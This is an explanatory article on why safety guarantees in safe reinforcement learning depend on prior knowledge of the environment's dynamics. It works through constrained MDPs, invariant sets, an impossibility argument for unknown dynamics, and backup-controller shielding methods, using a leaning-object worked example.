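# Why safe reinforcement learning guarantees depend on knowing the environment's dynamics

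## What does a safety guarantee promise, and where does the model of the environment enter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by acting, observing what follows and collecting a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to avoid certain outcomes, such as a collision, an overdose or a pressure vessel exceeding its limit. This requirement may apply during learning, afterwards, or both. The field draws on machine learning and on control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and process controllers, and much of its literature consists of proofs that a program will respect a stated safety constraint. Nearly all of these proofs assume something about how the environment responds to actions, and a proof no longer applies if its assumption is false.

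### Agents, dynamics and costs

The agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each time step, the environment is in a state, which includes everything that matters for what happens next (for a car, its own position, heading and speed and those of nearby cars). The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that determines the next state from the current state and action. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Designers choose the policy or let an algorithm choose it, but they do not choose the dynamics, and in most applications they know them only in part.

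The standard way to add safety to this setup is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by giving each state and action a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot bumps into something and 0 otherwise. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a budget d.

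An expected total cost depends on the environment's dynamics as well as the policy, because it is an average over all the trajectories that could occur, and the policy and the dynamics together produce those trajectories. The same driving policy has a different expected cost on dry asphalt than on ice. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes every constraint as a function of the policy alone and notes that it omits the transition probabilities "for simplicity". This shorthand is reasonable, but it hides the dynamics, which the designer usually doesn't know.

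The ingredient comes back as soon as someone tries to solve the problem. For a small, finite CMDP with known dynamics, an exact solution exists by linear programming, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain. The unknowns are numbers x(s, a), one for each state and action, which record how often the policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits counting for less. Total reward and total cost are then weighted sums of these numbers. One more set of equations keeps the bookkeeping honest, because the visits to a state must match the arrivals in it:

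Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)·ρ(s) + γ·Σ P(s | s′, a′)·x(s′, a′)

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, γ is the discount on later steps, the sum on the right runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The probabilities P are the dynamics. Without them we can't write the equations, and a search over x could return visiting patterns that no policy could produce.

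### Always, probably, on average

"The agent respects the constraint" can mean at least three things, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks by strength.

- Always: the constraint holds at every time step of every run. A torque limit on a robot arm calls for this if a single excess can wreck the motor.
- With probability at least 1 − δ: the constraint holds except in a fraction δ of cases, where the designer picks δ, say 0.01.
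- In expectation: the average total cost stays within the budget d. This is the CMDP constraint, and individual runs may go well over.

A probabilistic safety guarantee can apply to each step or to the whole episode. If each step is safe with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, a 100-step episode is free of violations only about 37% of the time. A joint chance constraint, which requires the whole episode to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, is therefore much stronger than a constraint that requires the same probability at each step.

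*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of the weakness of constraining an average. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and stop. Under a hard limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is 5 in every episode. If instead the *expected* damage must be at most c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. With c = 5, the average damage is again 5, but we can calculate that one episode in six ends with no damage, about one in three exceeds 5 units, and roughly one in forty reaches 20 or more. A limit on the average may be acceptable if the units are dents in a warehouse wall, but not if they are doses of radiation.

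A constraint on an average can still imply one on a probability if the cost is 1 for every step in an unsafe state. Any episode with a violation contains at least one such step, so the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of a violation, and a limit of 0.01 on the first caps the second at 1%. However, a policy can meet the probability constraint and still break the average one. If one episode in a hundred spends 50 steps in unsafe states and the rest spend none, the probability of a violation is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times the limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two formulations are not equivalent for this reason. Replacing the probability constraint with the average one keeps the safety guarantee but rules out some policies that the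 original constraint would have allowed.

Guarantees also differ in whether they cover only the final policy, once learning has converged, or every policy the agent tries along the way. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for cumulative costs typically guarantee safety only for the final policy, while algorithms for constraints that must hold at each step typically guarantee it throughout learning. Safety during learning is harder to achieve because the agent has to pick safe actions before it has gathered the data that would show which actions are safe. Training on a fixed set of recorded data avoids this danger, since the agent takes no real actions during training, but the finished policy can still be unsafe when it is first deployed under the actual dynamics.

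### A worked example with known dynamics

A system with one number for its state is enough to show where the model does its work. Let x measure how far some top-heavy object leans, let u be the push that a controller applies, and let the next state be

x⁺ = 1.2x + b·u

Without a push, the lean grows by a fifth at every step. The number b is how strongly a push affects the lean. The safe states are those between −1 and 1, and the controller's push u is limited to |u| ≤ 1. Suppose for now that b = 0.5 and that the designer knows it.

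The controller can keep the object within [−1, 1] forever because this interval is an invariant set, a set of states that the agent can remain in forever by choosing suitable actions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A set is control invariant if, from each of its states, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set, and forward invariant if one particular controller does this from every state in the set. The interval [−1, 1] is control invariant, and it is forward invariant under the controller u = −0.4x. With this controller, x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.2x = x, so the lean stays constant and the push never exceeds 0.4.

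A learning agent will want to do other things than stand still, so the designer needs to know which inputs are safe in each state. At x = 0.9, doing nothing gives 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, which is outside. For the next state to be at most 1, the push must satisfy

1.08 + 0.5u ≤ 1, hence 0.5u ≤ −0.08, hence u ≤ −0.16.

Every input from −1 to −0.16 is safe (the strongest push moves the state to 0.58), and every input above −0.16 is unsafe. To find this threshold, the designer uses b only in the last step, dividing the excess of 0.08 by 0.5. The earlier steps use only the state and the factor 1.2, which are enough to show that the controller must act. The size of b determines how hard it must push, and the sign of b determines the direction. A designer with the wrong b gets the wrong threshold even if the arithmetic is correct.

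In this example the safe set and the invariant set happen to coincide, but they would differ if the safe interval were widened to [−3, 3]. The strongest push removes 0.5 per step while the lean adds 0.2x, so the controller can keep x from growing only up to x = 2.5. From 2.8, even under the strongest push, the state moves to 2.86, then 2.93, then 3.02. The state 2.8 is therefore inside the safe interval, but the controller cannot stop the system from leaving it. This is why control theorists look for the maximum controlled invariant set, which *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) describes as all the initial states from which admissible inputs can keep the system within its constraints indefinitely. Here it is [−2.5, 2.5], and its edge is b divided by 0.2. The controller therefore needs the model both to choose a safe input and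 to determine the region where safe inputs exist.

### If, then

The example can be stated as a theorem. If the state starts in [−1, 1] and follows x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5u exactly, and the controller only uses allowed inputs that keep the next state in [−1, 1], then the state never leaves [−1, 1]. The proof is a one-line induction. The theorem is only about the equation, so measurement is needed to check whether a physical system obeys it.

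Guarantees in safe reinforcement learning have this conditional form, no matter how complex the mathematics. Brunke and colleagues point out that a guarantee comes only from the assumptions the designer made when setting up the problem. These assumptions vary from paper to paper, but a few recur.

- Known dynamics, as in the linear program above or the example with b = 0.5.
- Bounded model error. The designer has a nominal model, the single best guess at the dynamics, and a limit on how far the truth can be from it. In the example this might be "b is 0.5, give or take 0.1". Robust control, the branch of control theory that designs for the worst case, starts from such a bound.
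- A known invariant set, usually together with a controller that works inside it. Some planning methods look only a few steps ahead and require each plan to end in a region where a simple, trusted controller can take over.
- A safe initial policy, one that satisfies the constraints before any learning starts.
- Known noise: its distribution, or at least a limit on its size.
- Known smoothness constants. A Lipschitz constant, the commonest of these, caps how fast a function can change, so that what the agent has observed in one place limits what can happen close by.

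Not every theorem needs all of these assumptions, and some methods do not use an explicit model. Mestres and colleagues treat the dynamics as unknown and estimate costs from trial runs. Their bound on constraint violations still requires a Lipschitz condition, small enough steps and enough trial runs per update, and it applies from the start of training only if the initial policy is safe. They acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet some of these conditions.

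Stronger safety guarantees tend to require stronger assumptions. Hard safety at every step requires accurate models and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). In the review by Brunke and colleagues, methods with no prior model of the robot usually encourage safety without guaranteeing it.

### Ignorance and chance

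The example so far has no randomness in it. Real systems do, and the randomness is a different thing from not knowing b. Add a disturbance w to each step, a gust of wind perhaps:

x⁺ = 1.2x + b·u + w

If w never exceeds 0.05 in size, the designer allows for the worst gust, and the safe inputs at x = 0.9 shrink to u ≤ −0.26. If w instead follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.05, no input is certain to be safe, because w can be arbitrarily large. Even with b known exactly, the designer can then guarantee safety only with some probability. For example, u ≤ −0.325 keeps the next state within bounds at least about 95% of the time.

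Uncertainty about b is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and that data can reduce it. Each step yields an estimate of b, (x⁺ − 1.2x)/u, which is exact if there is no wind. With the bell-curve wind and a push of 0.1, one estimate has a standard error of 0.5, as large as b itself, and averaging a hundred of them reduces the error to 0.05. A push ten times as strong achieves the same error in one step, but the designer would have to risk it before knowing its effect.

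*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that treats random noise, such as wind, separately from uncertainty about the dynamics. The paper studies an agent that learns a model of its environment over many episodes. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, that the true dynamics differ from a nominal model by a function whose size and roughness stay below a known number B, and that at least one policy meets the cost budget, with some margin, under all the dynamics that the prior knowledge allows. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The expected cost is an average over the wind, so single runs may exceed the budget. The remaining probability, at most 2δ, accounts for the risk that misleading data or an unlucky draw of candidate models leaves the agent with a wrong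 picture of the dynamics.

Vignola and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that enforced the constraint only on the average learned model, treating that model as correct. This version violated the constraint in both of their simulated balancing tasks. The full algorithm, which enforces the constraint on many plausible models at once, did not violate it in either task.

With δ = 0.005, the theorem gives a 99% chance that the system is safe, provided its assumptions hold. The remaining 1% does not cover the possibility that B is too small or that the noise has fatter tails than a bell curve, and the theorem assigns no probability to either. The designer cannot solve this problem by dropping the assumptions. Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because nothing certifies even the first policy as safe.

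## Can an agent learn safely with no prior knowledge of its environment?

An agent with no prior knowledge of its environment cannot be guaranteed to learn safely if the guarantee covers its first actions. Vignola and colleagues remark that the problem is ill-posed, and a short proof shows that this is true for every learning algorithm.

### Two possible environments, one action

Suppose the designer has narrowed the environment down to two possible dynamics, F and G, and that at the current state no action is safe under both. The algorithm may choose its action in any way, including at random. Let p be the probability that the chosen action is safe under F, and q the probability that it is safe under G. No action is safe under both, so these are the probabilities of two events that cannot happen together, and

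p + q ≤ 1.

At least one of p and q is therefore at most 1/2. In the corresponding environment, the algorithm acts unsafely with probability at least 1/2.

The argument requires the algorithm to choose from the same distribution of actions in both environments. It does so at the first step, because the agent has observed nothing, and continues to as long as everything the agent observes is equally likely under F and G. More computing power doesn't help. Randomising helps a little, because a deterministic algorithm is certain to fail in one of the two environments, while one that flips a coin has an even chance of failing in each.

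The leaning object from the previous section follows x⁺ = 1.2x + b·u. At x = 0.9 with b = 0.5, the push must satisfy u ≤ −0.16 to keep the object in the safe interval. If b = −0.5, perhaps because the motor is wired backwards, the push must satisfy u ≥ 0.16. No push meets both conditions, so for at least one sign of b, an algorithm with no information about that sign has a probability of at least 1/2 of leaving the safe interval at the next step.

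Knowing the sign of b is not enough either. With b = 15, a push of −0.16 moves the object to 1.08 − 2.4 = −1.32, past the other end of the interval. The safe pushes for b = 15 lie between about −0.139 and −0.0053, and none of them is safe for b = 0.5. With b = 400, the safe pushes lie between about −0.0052 and −0.0002, which overlaps with neither of the other ranges. An algorithm's chances of choosing its first push from each of the three ranges add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/3. We can keep adding values of b, each more than 26 times the one before, and the safe ranges will never overlap. If b could be any positive number, then no algorithm can guarantee even a one-in-a-million chance that its first push is safe.

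A bounded range for b solves the problem. Suppose the designer knows that b lies between 0.25 and 1. The push has to be strong enough for the weakest case:

1.08 + 0.25u ≤ 1, hence u ≤ −0.32.

The push must also not overshoot, but even the strongest case, u = −1 with b = 1, only moves the object to 0.08. Every push from −1 to −0.32 is therefore safe for any b in the range. The controller u = −0.8x keeps the object safe from every state in [−1, 1], because it multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.8b, which is between 0.4 and 1. If the true b is 0.5, pushes between −0.32 and −0.16 would also have been safe, but the designer has ruled them out. If there is no wind, one step is enough to make them available again, because a push of −0.32 that leads to x⁺ = 0.92 means b must be 0.5.

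Whether the agent can learn safely also depends on the current state. At x = 0, every allowed push is safe for both b = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and a push of 0.1 moves the object to 0.05 or −0.05, which reveals the sign of b. This test also requires a bound on b. If b could be any number, every nonzero push would be unsafe for some b, and a push of zero would give no information about b.

### How much does the designer need to know?

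Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study the same kind of equation with more left unknown. The position follows x⁺ = a·x + b·u + w, where w is random noise and the agent knows neither a nor b. It has to keep the position near zero with little control effort, a standard test problem called the linear quadratic regulator, and the expected next position has to stay between two limits at every step. They point out that without prior knowledge no first action is guaranteed to be safe for all a and b. (Strictly speaking, their system starts at position zero, where doing nothing is safe for any a and b. The trouble starts one step later, when the noise has moved the position.)

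They make two assumptions about what the designer knows at the start.

- An initial box: a range for a and a range for b that contain the true values, with both ranges above zero.
- An initial controller: a known rule that, under the true dynamics, keeps the expected next position inside the limits with a small margin, from every position that the system is likely to reach.

The margin in the second assumption shrinks as the run gets longer. Apart from this margin, the assumption is that the designer can identify some safe controller, and Schiffer and Janson remark that safe learning is clearly impossible otherwise. Under these assumptions and some technical ones, they prove that for every a and b in the box, their algorithm obeys the limits throughout a run of T steps, except with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/T.

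The two assumptions overlap. Given the initial controller, the designer no longer needs to know that a and b are positive, because running that controller briefly with a little added randomness gives good enough estimates of both. This fits the two-model argument, since knowing a controller that is safe at x = 0.9 already determines the sign of b. Conversely, if the noise is bounded, a small enough box can replace the initial controller. The designer picks any a and b from the box and uses u = −(a/b)·x, which would bring the expected position to zero if the guess were right. An error in the guess moves the position away from zero by an amount that grows with the size of the box.

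We can apply their condition to the leaning object, leaving out noise and the shrinking margin. With a = 1.2 known and limits of ±1, the range for b can be at most 1/(1 + 1.2/b₀) wide, where b₀ is its lower end. A range from 0.45 to 0.55 meets the condition, since its width is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.27. The range from 0.25 to 1 does not, since its width is 0.75 and the maximum is 0.17. But u = −0.8x is safe for every b in that range, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

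For the leaning object with only b unknown, the prior knowledge needed can be worked out by hand. At x = 1, the hardest state, a single push is safe for every b in a positive range exactly when the range's lower end is at least 0.2 and its upper end is at most 11 times the lower end. For the general problem, Schiffer and Janson write that, to the best of their knowledge, the exact amount of prior information needed "has not been quantified". They call an initial box feasible if some controller is safe with high probability for every a and b in it. Feasibility is necessary for safe learning, and they describe their own assumptions as only slightly stronger.

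### A definition of safe learning, and a program that tests for it

For a different version of the problem, an algorithm can decide whether the prior knowledge is enough. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that follows an unknown rule x⁺ = f(x), such as a robot running a fixed policy. The experimenter chooses a starting state, watches the system for T steps, then restarts it from another state. The state must stay inside a safety region S throughout.

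Their definition starts from an initial uncertainty set U₀ of possible dynamics, which includes the true one. After each trial, the experimenter discards the dynamics that disagree with what happened, leaving a smaller set Uₖ after k trials. A starting state is safe to try if the system would stay inside S for T steps under *all* the remaining dynamics. Safe learning is possible if some sequence of trials narrows the uncertainty to any required accuracy, with each trial safe given what the experimenter knew before it. Discarding dynamics can only add to the set of safe starting states.

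The strongest results are for linear systems with T = 1. The rule is then x⁺ = Ax, where A is an unknown n × n matrix, and linear inequalities describe both S and U₀. A starting state x is safe if Ax lies in S for every remaining matrix A, and there are usually infinitely many such matrices. Ahmadi and colleagues handle this with linear programming duality. Each face of S gives a condition of the form h·y ≤ c. For a given x, the worst case is the largest value of h·Ax over the remaining matrices, and finding it is a linear program. This program has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. The maximum is at most c exactly when the dual has a solution with value at most c. A single linear program can therefore search for x and a dual solution for each face at the same time.

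Their algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. If only one matrix is consistent with the trials so far, return it.
2. Solve the linear program to find the cheapest safe starting state, given a price for each state.
3. If that state is a combination of earlier starting states, a trial there would add nothing, because the outcome follows from the earlier ones by linearity. In that case, move it slightly towards a safe state that is not such a combination.
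4. If there is no such safe state, stop and report that safe learning is impossible.

After trials from n linearly independent states, A can be found by solving a system of linear equations, so the algorithm never needs more than n trials. When the algorithm reports that safe learning is impossible, this is proven, because every safe state is then a linear combination of states already tried. Further safe trials can't rule out any of the remaining matrices, and more than one remains. Longer trials don't help either, because a starting state that is safe for many steps is also safe for one.

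In one of their examples, a matrix A maps each state to the next, and both coordinates of the state must stay between 1 and 3. The experimenter knows that the diagonal entries of A are between 1 and 2 and that the other two are between 0 and 1. The true matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). At first, the only safe starting state is (1, 1), because the worst possible matrix sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂), and any larger coordinate would push one of these above 3. The trial at (1, 1) leads to (1, 2). The entries of the first row must therefore sum to 1, which is only possible if they are 1 and 0. The entries of the second row sum to 2, which doesn't determine them. The state (2, 1), which the worst matrix would have sent to (5, 4), is now safe because its second coordinate will land between 2 and 3. A trial there leads to (2, 3), so the second row must be (1, 1). An experimenter who had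 to fix all the trials in advance could only have repeated (1, 1) and would never have found the second row.

The kind of prior knowledge matters as well as the amount. Ahmadi and colleagues note that knowing A is sparse (has few nonzero entries) or has low rank isn't enough for safe learning if nothing limits the size of its entries. A rank-one matrix can send any nonzero state to any other state in one step. The same difficulty arises when b is known to be positive but could be arbitrarily large.

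The definition lets the experimenter restart the system in any safe state, which makes safe learning easier. In an extension where the experimenter also picks a control input, the leaning object with b = ±0.5 would count as safely learnable, because the experimenter could start it at 0 and push gently. This approach does not help when the object is already at 0.9.

Newer methods for nonlinear or noisy systems also assume some prior knowledge. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) requires a control invariant set and a Lipschitz constant. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) starts with a set of possible dynamics and an initial safe set, then enlarges the safe set as data rule out some of those dynamics.

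### Recorded data, simulators and people

An agent that learns from recorded data, a simulator or human demonstrations before it acts is using prior knowledge. Each of these sources needs an assumption that connects it to the real environment.

Suppose the designer has thousands of recordings of the leaning object, all made while nobody was pushing it. They all fit x⁺ = 1.2x and are equally likely whether b is 0.5 or −0.5, so the two-model argument still applies. A single recorded push would show which value is correct, provided there is no wind, the equation has the right form, and nobody has changed the motor since.

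A simulator is a nominal model implemented in software. If its b is 0.5, training may well produce the controller u = −0.4x, which holds the simulated object still. If the real b is 0.25, the same controller multiplies the lean by 1.1 at each step, and an object that starts at 0.9 leaves the interval after two steps. More simulated training with b = 0.5 cannot correct this. Training on many values of b between 0.25 and 1 could lead to a safe controller such as u = −0.8x, but the designer would again be assuming that the true b is in that range.

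Demonstrations show which actions a person took in the states they visited. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) start from a policy learned from demonstrations or from a teacher, and stress that this policy may break the safety constraints. Their algorithm alternates between raising the reward, staying close to the baseline policy and moving back towards policies that satisfy the constraints. In five control tasks, it produced a tenth as many violations as competing methods, but it does not guarantee safety from the first step.

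An agent can learn more safely if it can keep asking a person for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions and tries to maximise its chance of never making an irreparable mistake. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn when no mistake is irreparable, the rate of questions can fall towards zero over time while the agent does almost as well as the mentor. In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent's basic rule is to act alone in states close to those it has already asked about and to ask in all others. The agent needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need a competent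 mentor and a measure of distance under which nearby states call for similar actions.

### Weaker promises that need less

The two-model argument rules out a guarantee that covers the first action, but an agent can still learn from a mistake. Suppose that the leaning object is at 0.9, that b is either 0.5 or −0.5, and that there is no wind. The agent pushes with u = −0.2. If b is −0.5, the object moves to 1.18, which is outside the safe interval, but the agent can now work out b. A full push of u = 1 brings the object back to 0.916, and the agent can keep it inside the interval from then on, so there is only one violation however long the run lasts.

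*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves results of this kind for CMDPs with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. Its guarantees depend on what the agent knows at the start.

If the agent knows a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the budget, then with probability at least 1 − δ it can stay within the budget in every episode. It repeats the known policy until it has enough data to show that other policies are safe, then picks the most promising policy whose cost stays within the budget even on a pessimistic estimate. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists and what its expected cost is, Liu and colleagues prove instead that the total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes follow. Earlier algorithms allowed it to grow with the square root of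 the number of episodes. This total lets episodes under the budget offset episodes over it, so one episode that exceeds the budget by 5 units and five that stay 1 unit below it add up to zero.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) uses a stricter measure of violation, in which safe episodes cannot make up for unsafe ones. If the problem is well posed (essentially, if some policy satisfies the constraints), its algorithm keeps the total violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero, but the total may still grow without limit. Safety in every episode again requires knowing a strictly safe policy and its costs. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is reasonable for a parked robot, but not for the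 leaning object, which falls over if the controller does nothing.

A safety guarantee can also cover only the policy found at the end of learning. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) analyzes how many samples an algorithm needs to find a policy with no constraint violations and a reward within ε of the best. The number grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the earlier method with zero violation, so halving ε takes about 4 times as much data instead of 32.

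All of these weaker guarantees assume that the agent can carry on after a violation. In the CMDP of Liu and colleagues, for instance, each episode starts from the same distribution of initial states, whatever happened in the previous one. That is realistic for a simulated robot or a warehouse cart that bumps into a shelf. But if the leaning object breaks when it leaves the interval, the first violation does all the damage, and a bound on the total number of violations is useless.

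## Where does the first safe policy come from?

Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee that an agent's first action is safe, so methods that guarantee safety from the start begin with something the designer already trusts. One option is a safe initial policy or a set of states known to be safe. The agent stays within what is known to be safe and extends it as it collects data. The other option is a simple, trusted backup controller that takes over when the method cannot certify that the learned policy's next action is safe.

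A backup policy is a stronger assumption than a safe initial policy, because it has to work from any state the learner reaches, while an initial policy only has to be safe from the states where episodes start. Methods with a backup therefore check at every step that the backup would still work from the next state.

### Checking that the backup still works

The leaning object from earlier follows x⁺ = 1.2x + b·u, with b known to lie between 0.25 and 1. The controller u = −0.8x keeps x inside [−1, 1] for every such b, so this controller can serve as the backup. A learner proposes its own pushes, and the method repeats the following steps.

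1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The method predicts the next state under every dynamics that is still plausible.
3. It checks that the backup could keep the system safe from each of the predicted states.
4. If the check succeeds, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup acts.

At x = 0.5, if the learner proposes a push of 0.3, the next state is between 0.675 and 0.9, depending on b. The backup can keep the object inside the interval from any of these states, so the push goes ahead. A proposed push of 0.6 leads to a state between 0.75 and 1.2, which may be outside the interval. The backup pushes with −0.4 instead, and the object moves to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. If b is 0.5, this switch was unnecessary, because the learner's push would have moved the object only to 0.9. Unnecessary switches become rarer as data narrow the range of b.

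The backup always has a safe action available because the previous round's check confirmed that it would. This holds for any learner, including a neural network that nobody has analysed.

Control engineers used this arrangement long before reinforcement learning researchers did. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, with a simple, verified controller as backup. A decision module switches to the backup when the system nears the edge of the region that the backup can handle.

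*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies the same idea to systems with unknown dynamics. It assumes a linear backup controller and an invariant set, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller, whatever the disturbances. The learner may leave this set as long as the backup could return the system to it within N steps without breaking a constraint on the way.

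Suppose the leaning object's safety limit were 1.2 and the designer had certified the backup only on [−1, 1]. If the learner's push takes the object to 1.1, a backup that pushes at full strength outside the interval moves it to 1.07, then 1.034, then 0.991 in the worst case, where b = 0.25. The learner's push is acceptable only if the horizon N is at least 3. A longer horizon gives the learner more freedom, but computing time grows roughly in proportion to N.

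Goodall's method learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown function and estimate the error of each prediction. It predicts the states that would follow if the learner acted once and the backup then took over, and draws an ellipsoid around each prediction. The learner's action goes ahead only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Each check has a small probability ε of being wrong, and these probabilities add up over a run. For a simulated hopping robot, with ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the theorem therefore guarantees safety with a probability of 90%.

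The shielded agent had no violations at the end of training in any of the ten simulated tasks, while two methods that constrain only the average cost still had unsafe episodes in most of them. But the shield let some violations through early in training, before the learned model was accurate. The theorem doesn't cover this early period because it assumes a well-calibrated model, one whose error bounds contain the true dynamics.

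### Spending a safety budget

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm for a CMDP with a cost budget d. Its backup is a complete policy, called the prior, which the designer obtains from a simulator or from recorded data. The theory assumes two things about the prior. First, from the starting states, it meets the budget under every dynamics in the initial uncertainty set. Second, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected future cost from any state under the true dynamics is no higher than that of the best safe policy. The second condition makes the prior usable as a backup in the middle of an episode.

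Before each action, SOOPER calculates

Φ = (cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a).

Here γ is the discount, t is the current step, and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and following the prior from then on. If Φ is below d, the agent takes the learner's action. If Φ reaches d, the prior chooses the action instead, and in the proof it also chooses every later action in the episode.

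Suppose the budget is 10, and ignore the discount. The agent has accumulated a cost of 4, and Q for its proposed action is 5, so Φ = 4 + 5 = 9 and the action goes ahead. The action adds a cost of 1. In the next state, the accumulated cost is 5 and Q for the new proposed action is 5.5. Now Φ = 10.5, which exceeds the budget, so the agent follows the prior instead. The expected total is still at most 9, because the earlier Q of 5 already included the cost of following the prior from this state. The proof of the safety theorem repeats this reasoning at every step.

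Computing the worst-case Q exactly would require a search over all plausible dynamics, which is intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the prior policy on the nominal model and adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. Wendl and colleagues derive a penalty weight that makes the result an upper bound on the worst case. The weight is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99, and inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so a less noisy system gets a larger penalty. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks, the penalties fall and the prior takes over less often.

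With this weight, by Theorem 1, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on how rough the dynamics are, a well-calibrated model and a safe prior.

The learner also needs a reason to improve on the prior. It trains on simulated episodes in the learned model. An episode ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. It does better by finding behaviour that is more rewarding and safe enough not to trigger the takeover. In ablation tests on a cart with a pole and on a race car, a version without these early endings did not reach the best safe performance, because the learner got no signal that it was triggering the prior.

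Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated control tasks, with priors trained under different dynamics from those of the test. SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the budget throughout training on all five. It used an ensemble of neural networks as its model and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The theorem does not show that this measure is well-calibrated, although Wendl and colleagues found it reliable in practice.

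The experiments also included a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while receiving commands 60 times a second. The prior came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the budget throughout learning and finished with about twice the prior's reward. This is better evidence than the simulated tasks, where the experimenters chose both the training and test dynamics, but it covers only one car on one course.

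If the prior is less safe than the theory assumes, SOOPER has no other policy to switch to. Suppose the prior's true expected cost is 12 and the budget is 10. The pessimistic estimate may well exceed 10 at the first step, but the rule can only respond by running the prior. The closest test of this situation is an experiment in the appendix, which added random noise to every action, up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the priors had trained without it. SOOPER still met its constraints in every task. Wendl and colleagues attribute this to priors that were conservative enough to absorb the noise. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a prior loses part of its safety margin, which is a milder failure than exceeding the budget.

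### Certifying a backup takes a model

Certifying a backup controller requires a model, because whether a controller keeps a system inside a region depends on the dynamics. But the backup was needed because there was no reliable model. The controller u = −0.4x from the simulator example looks like a perfect backup to a designer who believes b is 0.5, but it fails if b is really 0.25. The check in step 3 won't reveal the problem, because it uses the same wrong b.

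In Goodall's experiment with the hopping robot, the backup came from a linear approximation of the simulator's own equations, and its invariant set was small. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controlled the robot throughout. The robot scored exactly 1,000, which is the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, and earned nothing for moving forward. Goodall concludes that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup and the size of its invariant set, and that verifying large enough sets for complex systems is still an open problem.

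The problem is not completely circular, because keeping a system within a small region requires less knowledge than keeping it within a large one. To hold the leaning object within [−1, 1], b must be at least 0.2, since the push cannot exceed 1. To hold it within [−0.1, 0.1], a b of 0.02 is enough. A small region helps even more in nonlinear systems, because a linear approximation is usually accurate close to a resting point. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* suggests building the seed set in this way. The designer samples many plausible dynamics and looks for one energy-like quantity that falls at every step under all of them. The designer no longer needs an exact model but still has to supply the set of plausible ones.

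Other proposals for obtaining a backup also reduce the amount of knowledge required.

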